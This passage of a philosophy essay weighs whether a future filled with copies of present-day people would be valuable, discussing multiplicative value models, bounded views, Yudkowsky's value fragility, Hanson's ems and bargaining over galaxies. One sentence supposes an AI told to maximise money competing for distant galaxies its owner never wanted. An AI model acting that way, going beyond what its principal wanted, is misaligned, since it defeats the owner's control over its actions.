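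Moorhouse and MacAskill also think people tend to overrate attainable futures. Someone may believe that a better job would make life nearly perfect, then get the job and see how much else could improve. Common-sense utopia might likewise seem nearly perfect only until people had lived in it for a while. This is a reason to distrust a high estimate of its value, but it doesn't give us a lower one, because people can keep wanting more even when little improvement is possible.

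### Multiplying the factors

A single flaw could greatly reduce the value of a future if that value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Suppose there are five factors, each scored from 0 to 1, and a future scores 0.5 on all of them. Its value is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 3 per cent of the maximum, even though its average score is 50 per cent.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider the case where the five scores are random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The expected value of the future is again about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of only 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile about 0.48. If 0.48 is the best anyone could realistically hope for, only about 1.5 per cent of futures would be at least half as good as that.

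They say a future of happy and free clones could fall far short of the ideal. Suppose it scores 0.9 for happiness, 0.9 for freedom and 0.05 for diversity. Multiplying the scores gives a value of about 0.04, roughly 95 per cent less than the 0.81 that happiness and freedom alone would give. Averaging the three scores gives about 0.62.

Multiplying the factors is appropriate only if they depend on each other for their value. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the future to a person's life, in which severe depression can spoil good health and a loving family, which is plausible because a depressed person can't enjoy those goods. But the music teacher can still enjoy her freedom if she has a trillion copies, so it is much less clear why a lack of diversity should make her freedom nearly worthless. Baum and Owe, who think diversity has value but not very much, would presumably deny that its absence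 could make everything else nearly worthless.

The model therefore shows how a mostly excellent future could have little value, but it gives someone who doubts the value of diversity no reason to include it among the factors.

### Views with no upper limit

On the total view, value has no upper limit and grows in proportion to the resources that people use well. Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies that humanity could affect. Even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would therefore achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Common-sense utopia, confined to one solar system, would achieve far less.

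A future of present-day people spread across every galaxy would avoid this problem, but it could still use its resources badly. In the earlier allocation example, human lives yielded 4 points of welfare per unit and the best lives yielded 10, so an all-human universe had 40 per cent of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the real gap to be much larger, because they think a few ways of using resources are probably far better than almost all the others. If the best use were a thousand times as good as a present-day life on the same resources, a universe full of present-day people would have 0.1 per cent of the possible value.

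Part of their evidence is how much human experiences differ in intensity. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. They doubt he would really have made the trade, but take the remark as a sign of how intense the experience was. In one survey they cite, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If human brains, which are all very similar, can produce such a range, quite different minds might produce a wider one.

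This gives some reason to expect that the best experiences are much better than ordinary ones, but not that they are a thousand times better for the same resources. Memories of intensity are unreliable, and an intense experience need not be valuable. A mind capable of extraordinary bliss might also need far more energy than a human mind. The evidence supports a wide range of estimates below 1, and the total view alone doesn't narrow that range.

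### Biological and digital people

How many present-day people the universe could hold depends on whether they are biological humans or minds run on computers. In his work on "astronomical waste", the loss from leaving cosmic resources unused, Bostrom estimated how many people the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, could support. With ten billion biological humans around an average star, it could hold about 10^23 people. If the same stars powered computers running human minds, it could support about 10^38 human lives every century.

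If biological lives last about a century, the digital population would have around a quadrillion (10^15) times as many lives. Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn later estimated totals for a much larger region over its whole future, at about 10^35 biological people or 10^58 digital ones, a ratio of 10^23. The two ratios differ by a factor of a hundred million, so neither is precise, but both are huge.

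Soares and Bensinger's Pretty Good benchmark assumes that people run on computers. On the total view, a biological universe of equally happy people would have only about a quadrillionth of the benchmark's value by Bostrom's earlier figures, so it would probably count as Conscious Meh. It would rank lower only because it held far fewer people.

The ratio also affects the argument from certainty about human minds. If a failed digital mind would feel nothing, the biological population would have more expected welfare only if the chance of success were below about one in a quadrillion. Hardly anyone can be that confident that digital minds would have no experiences. But if half of the possible failures would suffer as much as successful minds flourish, the digital population would have positive expected welfare only if the chance of success were above one third. On the total view, the risk that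 digital minds would suffer therefore matters far more than the risk that they would feel nothing.

How much value a larger population adds also depends on the population axiology. On the average view, it has no advantage if everyone is equally well off. On MacAskill's Saturation View, the advantage of a larger population of copies shrinks once their part of the map is nearly full. None of this favours strange minds over human ones, since the digital people in Bostrom's estimate differ from other humans only in what runs their minds.

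### Views with an upper limit

People who reject the total view because it lets tiny chances of enormous value outweigh near-certain goods may prefer a view on which value has an upper limit. Common-sense utopia can come close to that limit, but only if the limit applies in a particular way.

Suppose it applies to the value of the whole universe, including any distant aliens. The universe may be so large that everything humanity could do would change its value only slightly. Over such a small part of the curve, value still rises almost in proportion to resources, just as a short stretch of a circle looks straight. Common-sense utopia would again have a tiny fraction of the value humanity could add.

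The result is different if the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, and is low enough that one excellent solar system would provide most of the value it allows. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the contrast by giving common-sense utopia a value of 0.8 on some bounded views and 0.0001 on an unbounded one. These figures are invented, but they show how two people could agree about everything that happens in a future and still disagree widely about how close it comes to the best possible one.

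Views with a low limit on humanity's contribution also differ in how they combine good and bad. One method is to add up the good and the bad separately, apply a limit to each total, and then subtract the bad from the good. Suppose people settle all 10^22 stars within reach and one part in 10^22 of what they create is bad. That amounts to one star system's worth of bad. If the two limits are equal, and one star system's worth of good gets at least halfway to the limit, this amount of bad removes at least half of the possible value.

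This would greatly reduce the value of a universe of ordinary people. Bad experiences such as toothache, losing a parent and lying awake worrying make up much more than one part in 10^22 of the experience of typical, fairly happy people of 2022. If such people filled every galaxy, the total good and the total bad would both be near their limits and would almost cancel out. That universe could then be worth less than a common-sense utopia around a single star. If badness had no limit, it could even be worse than nothing. Adding up whole lives instead of experiences could avoid this, since a life with some toothache can still count as good.

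The other method is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. Both common-sense utopia and a universe of fairly happy people could then have close to the maximum value. But if a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled the good in some other galaxies, adding one common-sense utopia around one more star would raise the future's value from zero to nearly the maximum, which seems wrong.

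Moorhouse and MacAskill think these difficulties make it unlikely that common-sense utopia is close in value to the best possible futures. But the total view's preference for tiny chances is also very hard to accept. Their argument also considers only moral views on which any two prospects are comparable, which they acknowledge is a substantial assumption. Someone who thinks a human civilisation and an alien one can be good in incomparable ways may be unable to give a single percentage for the value of a future of present-day people.

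There is also no neutral way to average the answers. If we have equal confidence in three views, two bounded ones that give 0.8 and an unbounded one that gives 0.0001, the average is about 0.53. This calculation assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject that assumption because it makes the unbounded view's influence depend on the size of the reachable universe. If astronomers discovered that the reachable universe was a billion times larger than they had thought, the unbounded view would lose nearly all its influence over choices about any fixed number of people. The methods they find more plausible give the unbounded view more influence, so common-sense utopia looks further from the best feasible future.

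### Does losing one value lose nearly everything?

Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that losing a single human value could leave the future nearly worthless, not just short of the best: "a single blow and all value shatters". He describes three such futures. In the first, a mind has almost every human value except the dislike of repetition, so it finds one highly optimised experience and replays it until the end of time, throughout all the space it can reach. In the second, a mind values the feeling of discovery but not real discovery, so it feels constant novelty while nothing new happens. In the third, a mind makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them.

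He would welcome a galaxy of beings who look nothing like him and whose lives he could never understand, so he is not arguing for keeping people as they are. But he claims that such a future will come about only if whatever steers it has inherited human values in detail, including the wish for new things.

The first example resembles the most extreme Uniform future, but it is more monotonous than the music teacher's town. Her universe repeats the same lives, while the mind in Yudkowsky's example has no variety even within its own experience. Someone could agree that his future is nearly worthless and still think hers is very good.

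In *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, questions the whole argument. She notes that the usual examples leave out an important value, as if a person had tried to describe a face and forgotten the nostrils. AI systems that learn from many pictures of faces don't usually make that kind of mistake, and the imperfect faces they produce still look very much like faces. Grace suggests that a system that learned what human flourishing looks like might similarly get it a little wrong without losing everything valuable about it.

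She also doubts that a mistake would have to be permanent. Some corporations and political processes already have aims that differ from most people's, and laws and social pressure partly correct them. If AI gained influence gradually, people might correct its values too, provided they could do so faster than its influence grew. She thinks the result might be a "wondrous utopia", though not the best one people could have designed after thousands of years of thought.

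Soares objected to the comparison with faces. He argued that the relevant test is whether a system's most facelike possible image looks human, because a powerful AI would search for extremes. Another commenter replied that modern image generators don't have this problem, however powerful they become. The reply is good evidence about generators that imitate examples, but an AI that searched all possible futures for the highest score might behave differently.

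In his essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees with Grace that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special kinds of small mistake. The best general argument he has found for fragility is that two measures of value can match on familiar options but differ at the extremes. For example, two people might both favour giving to charity, but one might ultimately want a universe of pure bliss and the other an end to all suffering, even if that meant an empty universe. Carlsmith thinks this argument doesn't prove that values have to be exactly right.

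He also points out that some people, including friends of his, don't object to repeating the best experience forever. If Yudkowsky is right, their ideal future would be about as worthless to him as one full of paperclips. Carlsmith doesn't accept this. He doesn't much like the idea of a universe where people have blissful experiences cut off from reality, but he thinks it would be worth giving up a lot to get that universe instead of paperclips.

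Part of this disagreement may be about what to compare a future with. Carlsmith compares bliss with a universe that contains nothing of value, and Grace's wondrous utopia is very good by present standards. Either future could be immensely better than nothing and still have only a thousandth of the value of the best feasible future. So Grace could be right that a slightly mistaken future would be wonderful, even if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that it would miss most of what was possible. Only Yudkowsky's stronger claim, that such a future would contain almost nothing of worth, conflicts with Grace's.

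### How much of what is possible is human

MacAskill replied to Grace that a varied but wholly human future could miss most of the possible value if the Saturation View is roughly right. If human kinds of experience made up 1 per cent of the map of possible experiences, and equal-sized parts of the map had the same maximum value, humans could achieve at most 1 per cent of the maximum for the whole map, however many people there were.

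A civilisation might not have enough resources for this ceiling to matter, though. Suppose it could spread welfare evenly over the whole map, with every part needing the same resources to reach a given brightness, and brightness follows *x*/(*x* + 1), as in the nine-type model. If its resources could bring the whole map to half its maximum brightness, using them only for human experiences would achieve about 2 per cent as much value as spreading them evenly. If they could bring the whole map to one ten-thousandth of its maximum, using them only for human experiences would achieve about 99 per cent as much, because even the human part would still be far below its maximum brightness.

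The 1 per cent figure is only an assumption. MacAskill's theory allows some parts of the map to have a higher maximum value than others. The human part could therefore be small and still hold much of the value, perhaps because love and understanding are among the best things any mind could have.

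## Whether a future shaped by humans would become uniform

A universe of towns like the music teacher's would need a cause. People with enough power might want one, or it might result from economic competition or from separate choices that nobody coordinated.

### What people want from the far future

No survey seems to have asked people whether they would like a universe of replicas. Psychologists have asked about extinction and population size, and their results give some indirect evidence.

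*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, reports on studies of 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. In one study, some participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Parfit, who devised the original comparison, thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was greater than the difference between the first and second, because extinction also prevents all later generations. Across the studies, people wanted to prevent human extinction but generally didn't share his view that it is uniquely bad. More people judged extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, when the catastrophe caused less direct harm, or when the researchers prompted them to think about long-term consequences.

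If people judge even human extinction mainly by the immediate deaths it causes, few of them can have a settled preference about how to fill billions of galaxies.

People seem to care how long humanity lasts. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that participants preferred a longer history with fewer people alive at once, such as one million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter one with more. The longer history contains 300 billion years of life, the same total as ten billion people living for thirty years. Someone with this preference wants humanity to continue, but is content with a small population and has no particular reason to copy anyone.

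*The long-term future: an attitude survey* reports the responses of 403 college-educated Americans who had first read two passages, the second of which argued that bigger populations are better and that people should eventually spread beyond the solar system. Respondents showed more support for spreading to other solar systems than for having a population of ten billion rather than one billion, so many people who like the idea of settling space may not care much about filling it. The result is shaky, though. One reader asked why the survey had included the passages, and another thought many respondents had misunderstood the scenario.

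In *Who Cares About The Future?*, the economist Robin Hanson listed 32 things that people might try to promote through their actions and ran 24 polls on them, which drew 2,932 responses. Deep values came second, intellectual opinions third and moral norms fifth, while family came eighth and DNA eleventh. The respondents presumably follow Hanson online and may be unusually fond of ideas. According to *Preferences for the long-term future [an abandoned research idea]*, studies in this field have typically used small samples that often differ greatly from the general population.

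People who think about the far future disagree about who should inhabit it. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which a great future has recognisably human values, with the "worthy successor" idea associated with Dan Faggella, on which a great future is radically different from humanity today. Neither side is asking for copies of present-day humans, and a future with human values could contain at least as many ways of life as Earth does.

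The people who come closest to supporting a future of replicas are probably the readers who told MacAskill that Homogeneity really is the best possible future, and Carlsmith's friends who don't mind repeating the best experience forever. There is no evidence that they are numerous, and their reasoning supports copying whichever life is best, which might not be human.

A small group of people who want copies of themselves could still end up with far more galaxies than their numbers would suggest. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a companion essay to *No Easy Eutopia*, points out that some wants are much harder to satisfy than others. Once people are millions of times richer, they will spend most of any further wealth on whichever of their wants is hardest to satisfy. Someone might want 2,000 identical blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. The desire for copies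 would have to compete with other wants that have no natural limit, such as collecting galaxies for their own sake or building ever more shrines to oneself.

### Copying the most productive workers

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes how a population might become much more uniform without anyone wanting it to. An em, short for emulation, is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Hanson supposes that engineers learn to make ems before they build other machines that can do most human jobs, and applies ordinary economics to the resulting labour market. Here is a rough version of his argument, with invented figures for two accountants.

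1. A new copy of a worker costs little more than the computer that runs it. The supply of labour therefore grows until wages fall to about the cost of the computer.
2. Owners rent their computers to whoever will pay the most. If copies of one accountant earn 101 a day on a given machine and copies of another earn 100, competition between the first accountant's copies pushes the rent up towards 101.
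3. The second accountant's copies can't pay the rent. They disappear from the trade, although they are 99 per cent as productive.
4. Other trades go the same way but have different winners, because an excellent accountant may be a poor nurse.

Hanson expects most ems to be copies of fewer than about a thousand people. In a population of a trillion, each of those people would have at least a billion copies on average. The copies would differ slightly because they would separate at different times and do different work, rather like the narrator's copies in *Birthday Parties and Actuaries*.

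The steps follow from fairly standard economics, and something like the third happened when recordings let a few singers reach audiences that had once supported many local performers. Listeners still wanted a variety of singers, though, and nobody knows how much variety employers would want among accountants.

The argument also depends on which technologies arrive first. If other machines can do the work more cheaply, nobody has a commercial reason to copy people. Hanson thinks the age of ems might last only a year or two, though it would seem much longer to ems that ran faster than human brains. What came next could be quite different, so his forecast is weak evidence about who will live around distant stars a million years later.

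### Traits that don't pay

Over a longer period, competition could change the workers themselves. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considers minds that can copy and alter themselves freely. A mind that spends time on music or jokes for their own sake has less time for acquiring resources and making more copies. Such pastimes may have helped our ancestors compete, for instance by displaying their intelligence to possible mates and allies. If minds could prove their abilities with less effort, the pastimes would lose this advantage and might eventually disappear. Bostrom also worries that minds could hand over one mental task after another to efficient standard modules until nothing conscious was left.

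Even a slight advantage matters if it lasts. If two groups start with the same wealth, and one grows by 1 per cent a year and the other by 2 per cent, the second will be about 19,000 times as rich as the first after a thousand years. The slower group will end up with hardly any of the total, even if nobody attacks it or persuades it to change.

According to Forethought, one way a good future could fail to arrive is that evolutionary forces determine what happens and humanity never really chooses. The traits that spread need not all be bad. People who care about the distant future tend to save more, so patience might spread, and altruists might choose to have more children. But patience can serve any goal. A family that saved for ten thousand years to build a bigger monument than its neighbour's would gain as much from compound interest as a family that saved to help strangers.

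Competition doesn't necessarily make everyone alike. Natural selection has eliminated many traits, but Earth still has millions of species because there are so many ways to survive and reproduce. A competitive galaxy might have a similar range of specialists and be varied in most respects, but uniformly lack certain things we value, such as an interest in music.

Competition is therefore unlikely to produce a Uniform future of present-day people. The music teacher spends her evenings at school concerts and her savings on a better piano, so competition that went on long enough to remove her rivals would probably remove her too.

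### When everyone chooses the same life

Free choice could also make the future uniform. MacAskill imagines many future beings who each try to make their own life as good as possible, and who all arrive at the same best life or the same few best experiences. The result may be far more uniform than any of them would like. He suggests that variety could then be what he calls a moral public good. A public good, such as street lighting, benefits people whether or not they have paid for it, so everyone is tempted to let others pay. The benefit of a moral public good is a world that people think is better, even if their own lives are no happier.

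In a simple model of the difficulty, a million groups can each choose life A, worth 10 to them, or a unique life, worth 9. Each group also values variety, at 0.00001 for every group that chooses a unique life.

| What the groups do | Value to each group |
|---|---:|
| All choose life A | 10 |
| All choose different lives | 9 + 10 = 19 |

Every group prefers the second outcome. But if only one group gives up life A, it loses 1 and gains only 0.00001, so without an agreement all of them stay with A.

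An agreement might not be hard to reach if everybody wanted one. If it depended on donations, the record so far is not encouraging. Forethought puts billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. Billionaire philanthropy comes to around $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income.

People may well also disagree about which life is best. Forethought argues that if there are no objective moral facts, even two people who had both become classical utilitarians would probably disagree about which experiences were best and which kinds of brain produced them most efficiently, because there are so many possibilities. Each might fill their own galaxies with copies of something different. People are more likely to converge if there are objective facts about which experiences are best and future advisers can discover them, though they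 might still not want to act on what they learned.

Self-interest is another obstacle, because the best experiences may be open only to minds very unlike ours. If the music teacher had to stop being herself to enjoy the best possible life, she might reasonably decide to stay as she is. Her neighbours, who start out different from her, would face the same choice.

### A rule against change

A population that became uniform by accident could become varied again. For uniformity to last, something would have to prevent people from changing, as lock-in would.

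A ruler who wanted uniformity would need to control settlement before independent groups left, and then enforce the rules over enormous distances. Advanced AI might make that enforcement possible. Forethought expects that superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could make contracts impossible to break. A government might send the same AI system with every ship, with instructions to stop the settlers from altering themselves. This is speculative, since nobody has such technology, but it would remove the usual reason for thinking that an interstellar empire couldn't hold together.

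The ruler would also need a motive for making everyone alike. Rulers have often wanted obedience, but obedient people can differ in nearly every other way. A ruler could conceivably be vain enough to want to fill a galaxy with copies of himself. A ban on new kinds of mind seems more likely, because ordinary attachment to human life could motivate it and it wouldn't require a tyrant. Forethought notes that under majority rule, most people could forbid something they cared little about even if a minority valued it highly. Under such a ban, people would still vary within the present human range rather than being copies.

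Some readers of Forethought's drafts thought that even a world dictator could, in good conditions, work out what was truly valuable and then pursue it. Forethought is doubtful, since politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook. Even a sincere dictator might threaten variety, because one who concluded that the total view was correct would have a reason to fill the universe with the most efficient life, and nobody would be in a position to object.

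Soares considers a future in which humans carry on indefinitely without building advanced AI or greatly raising their own intelligence. He finds this so implausible that he has to suppose someone is running our world as a simulation and keeps preventing both advances. Otherwise, he says, he would assume that humanity had collapsed into a "permanent bioconservative dictatorship" that forbade people to alter human nature.

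For this scenario, Soares roughly estimates a 50 per cent chance that aliens who evolved naturally eventually overpower us, a 30 per cent chance that an AI built by aliens does so, and a 20 per cent chance that humans keep control of their region of space. These estimates depend on his view that intelligent life is probably fairly common, for which he sees weak to moderate evidence in the fact that humans appeared so early. He calls the numbers unstable and says he made them up off the cuff. If he is right about aliens, anyone who hopes to preserve people exactly as they are faces a problem, because a civilisation that refuses to become more capable is likely to lose the space it wanted to fill.

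Soares doesn't conclude that machines should make all the decisions. He thinks it entirely plausible that a well-designed AI would set up some safeguards and hand many choices back to people, who would then have a large say in what new minds they created or became. Such a Human-shaped future could be very strange.

### Distance and disagreement

Modern societies have become more alike in some respects. Forethought cites the World Values Survey, which has found a general shift from traditional to secular values as countries industrialise, and from emphasising survival to emphasising self-expression. Some of the convergence comes from outside pressure. The Mormon Church, for example, defended polygamy until the US government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Trade and the fear of war also give people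 reasons to conform.

These pressures would weaken with distance. A message takes up to about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so a government at one end could hardly put pressure on a church at the other. Latin developed into several languages in much less than two thousand years, among people who lived within a few months' travel of each other. Settlers in different star systems would have far longer to diverge, and they would have different planets to adapt to.

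People's moral views might also drift apart. Forethought compares people today to walkers who set out from the same spot and have gone ten metres. They are bound to be close together now, but they may not be after a hundred miles. With better technology, some people would remain basically human, some would enhance their bodies, and others would move onto computers and take many different forms. They would also consult AI advisers with different training and personalities.

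This is probably the best reason to expect variety, because it relies on what has already happened to languages, religions and species, whereas permanent uniformity would need an institution more durable than any in history.

However, this applies only to people who can change. A computer program can be stored with enough backup copies to correct almost any error, and if isolated towns all ran from the same program, distance would help keep them identical. So whether settling space leads to variety depends a good deal on whether the settlers are free to rewrite themselves.

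### Dividing space between different values

Disagreement produces variety only if the losing side gets something. Forethought is hopeful about this because people with different values often want different resources. In its main example, a majority would be almost fully satisfied with a common-sense utopia, while a smaller group wants the greatest possible sum of welfare. The majority could have the Milky Way and the smaller group all the other galaxies people can reach, so both would get a future close to the best they could imagine.

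*Stratified Utopia* develops a similar idea in more detail, dividing values into mundane ones, such as raising children or going to parties at the weekend, and exotic ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. Mundane values mostly concern things near Earth in space and time, and more galaxies would do little to satisfy them. Exotic values apply equally everywhere, and more resources always help to satisfy them.

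A bargain would appeal to both sides because they value resources differently. For example, people with mundane values might rate all the nearby resources at 100 and all the distant ones at 1, while people with exotic values do the reverse.

| Division of resources | Value to the mundane side | Value to the exotic side |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each side gets half of the nearby and half of the distant resources | 50.5 | 50.5 |
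| The mundane side gets everything nearby, and the exotic side everything distant | 100 | 100 |
| The other way round | 1 | 1 |

The second arrangement gives each side nearly twice as much as an equal split would. Markets would tend towards it, as would two parties bargaining with equal power. Even a dictator who held both sorts of value might choose it.

The essay describes space as ten nested shells with Earth at the centre. In the innermost, people still drive to school and do ordinary jobs, but there is no factory farming or extreme poverty. The next few have better government, lives that last for centuries, and material abundance. Further out, people choose their own bodies, first biological and then mechanical. The shells after that contain simulated worlds whose inhabitants still have recognisably human minds, and then minds that aren't human in any meaningful sense. The ninth shell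 contains whatever has the most welfare, perhaps vast numbers of tiny minds in constant euphoria. The tenth contains matter arranged to suit some idealised value, possibly with nobody to experience anything.

The music teacher would live near the centre. Firewalls would prevent information from flowing inwards, so she might never learn what was happening elsewhere. The arrangement is by location rather than by date because, if it were by date, her descendants' allotted million years would eventually end.

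The future as a whole would be extremely varied, but most of it might be uniform, because the outer shells contain nearly all the space and the values that govern them are the most likely to favour endless copies of one efficient pattern. A reader of the essay thought the outer region would more likely be split between many competing values. The same reader imagined everyone staying on Earth as a traditional human while millions of their copies lived in space. That would produce near copies of billions of different people, a more varied population than Hanson's thousand originals.

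*Stratified Utopia* rates the likelihood of this outcome at only about 5 per cent, based on rough estimates for four premises:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---:|
| Resources go to the values that care about them most | 75% |
| Both sorts of value have comparable influence when the division is made | 50% |
| They still want different resources at that point | 45% |
| The division lasts | 30% |

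Multiplying the four probabilities gives 5 per cent, provided that each assumes the premises before it are true. The third premise could fail because mundane values might change. Someone could tell an AI to make as much money as possible, and the AI might compete for distant galaxies that its owner never wanted. The fourth could fail if attackers have the advantage over defenders, or if nobody can enforce an old promise. One critic adds that a war over values would probably end with a single winner, and that some people's ideal worlds are unbearable to others, however far away those worlds are.

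Bargaining doesn't always preserve variety, either. Forethought observes that the same resources may serve two groups' different aims. Those who care only about bliss and those who care mainly about wisdom, for example, could agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. If one design served everyone's purposes better than separate ones, a bargain could lead to copies of it everywhere. And if two groups each want as many galaxies as possible for incompatible uses, they have little to offer each other.

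Bargains also need several parties, and if only a handful of people hold power, fewer values will be represented. Those with power could make threats as well as offers. For example, one group could threaten to create something that another finds horrible unless that group gives up its galaxies. Forethought regards threats that are carried out as a serious danger to the value of the future, even if they use only a small fraction of its resources.

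### How likely each kind of uniformity is

Exact copies of present-day people seem very unlikely to fill the universe. Hanson's labour market would produce near copies, and longer competition would alter them. The total view gives no special reason to copy humans. A ruler or a rich eccentric attached to one particular life might want to copy it, but they would need secure control of most of the galaxies. The surveys show no demand for such a future, though they are too limited to rule it out. Exact copies of some other mind, designed for welfare or for an alien purpose, are much more plausible, especially far from Earth.

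If human minds ever run on computers and remain useful, near copies of present-day people could well be common for a while, because there would be a commercial reason to make them. But the technology may never exist, or may arrive too late to matter. For near copies to persist for millions of years, somebody would have to keep them from changing after the commercial reason for copying them had gone. I think the chance of that is well below 50%, but I don't have much confidence in any more exact figure.

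The case for keeping a population within the present human range is strongest if it occupies only part of space. Many people want humanity to continue, and preserving it near Earth would take very little from the rest of civilisation. If the same limits applied in every galaxy, everyone who wished to become something else, or to create a new kind of mind, would be prevented from doing so for as long as the stars lasted. A single group with different plans could also escape on a fast ship and settle a large part of space.
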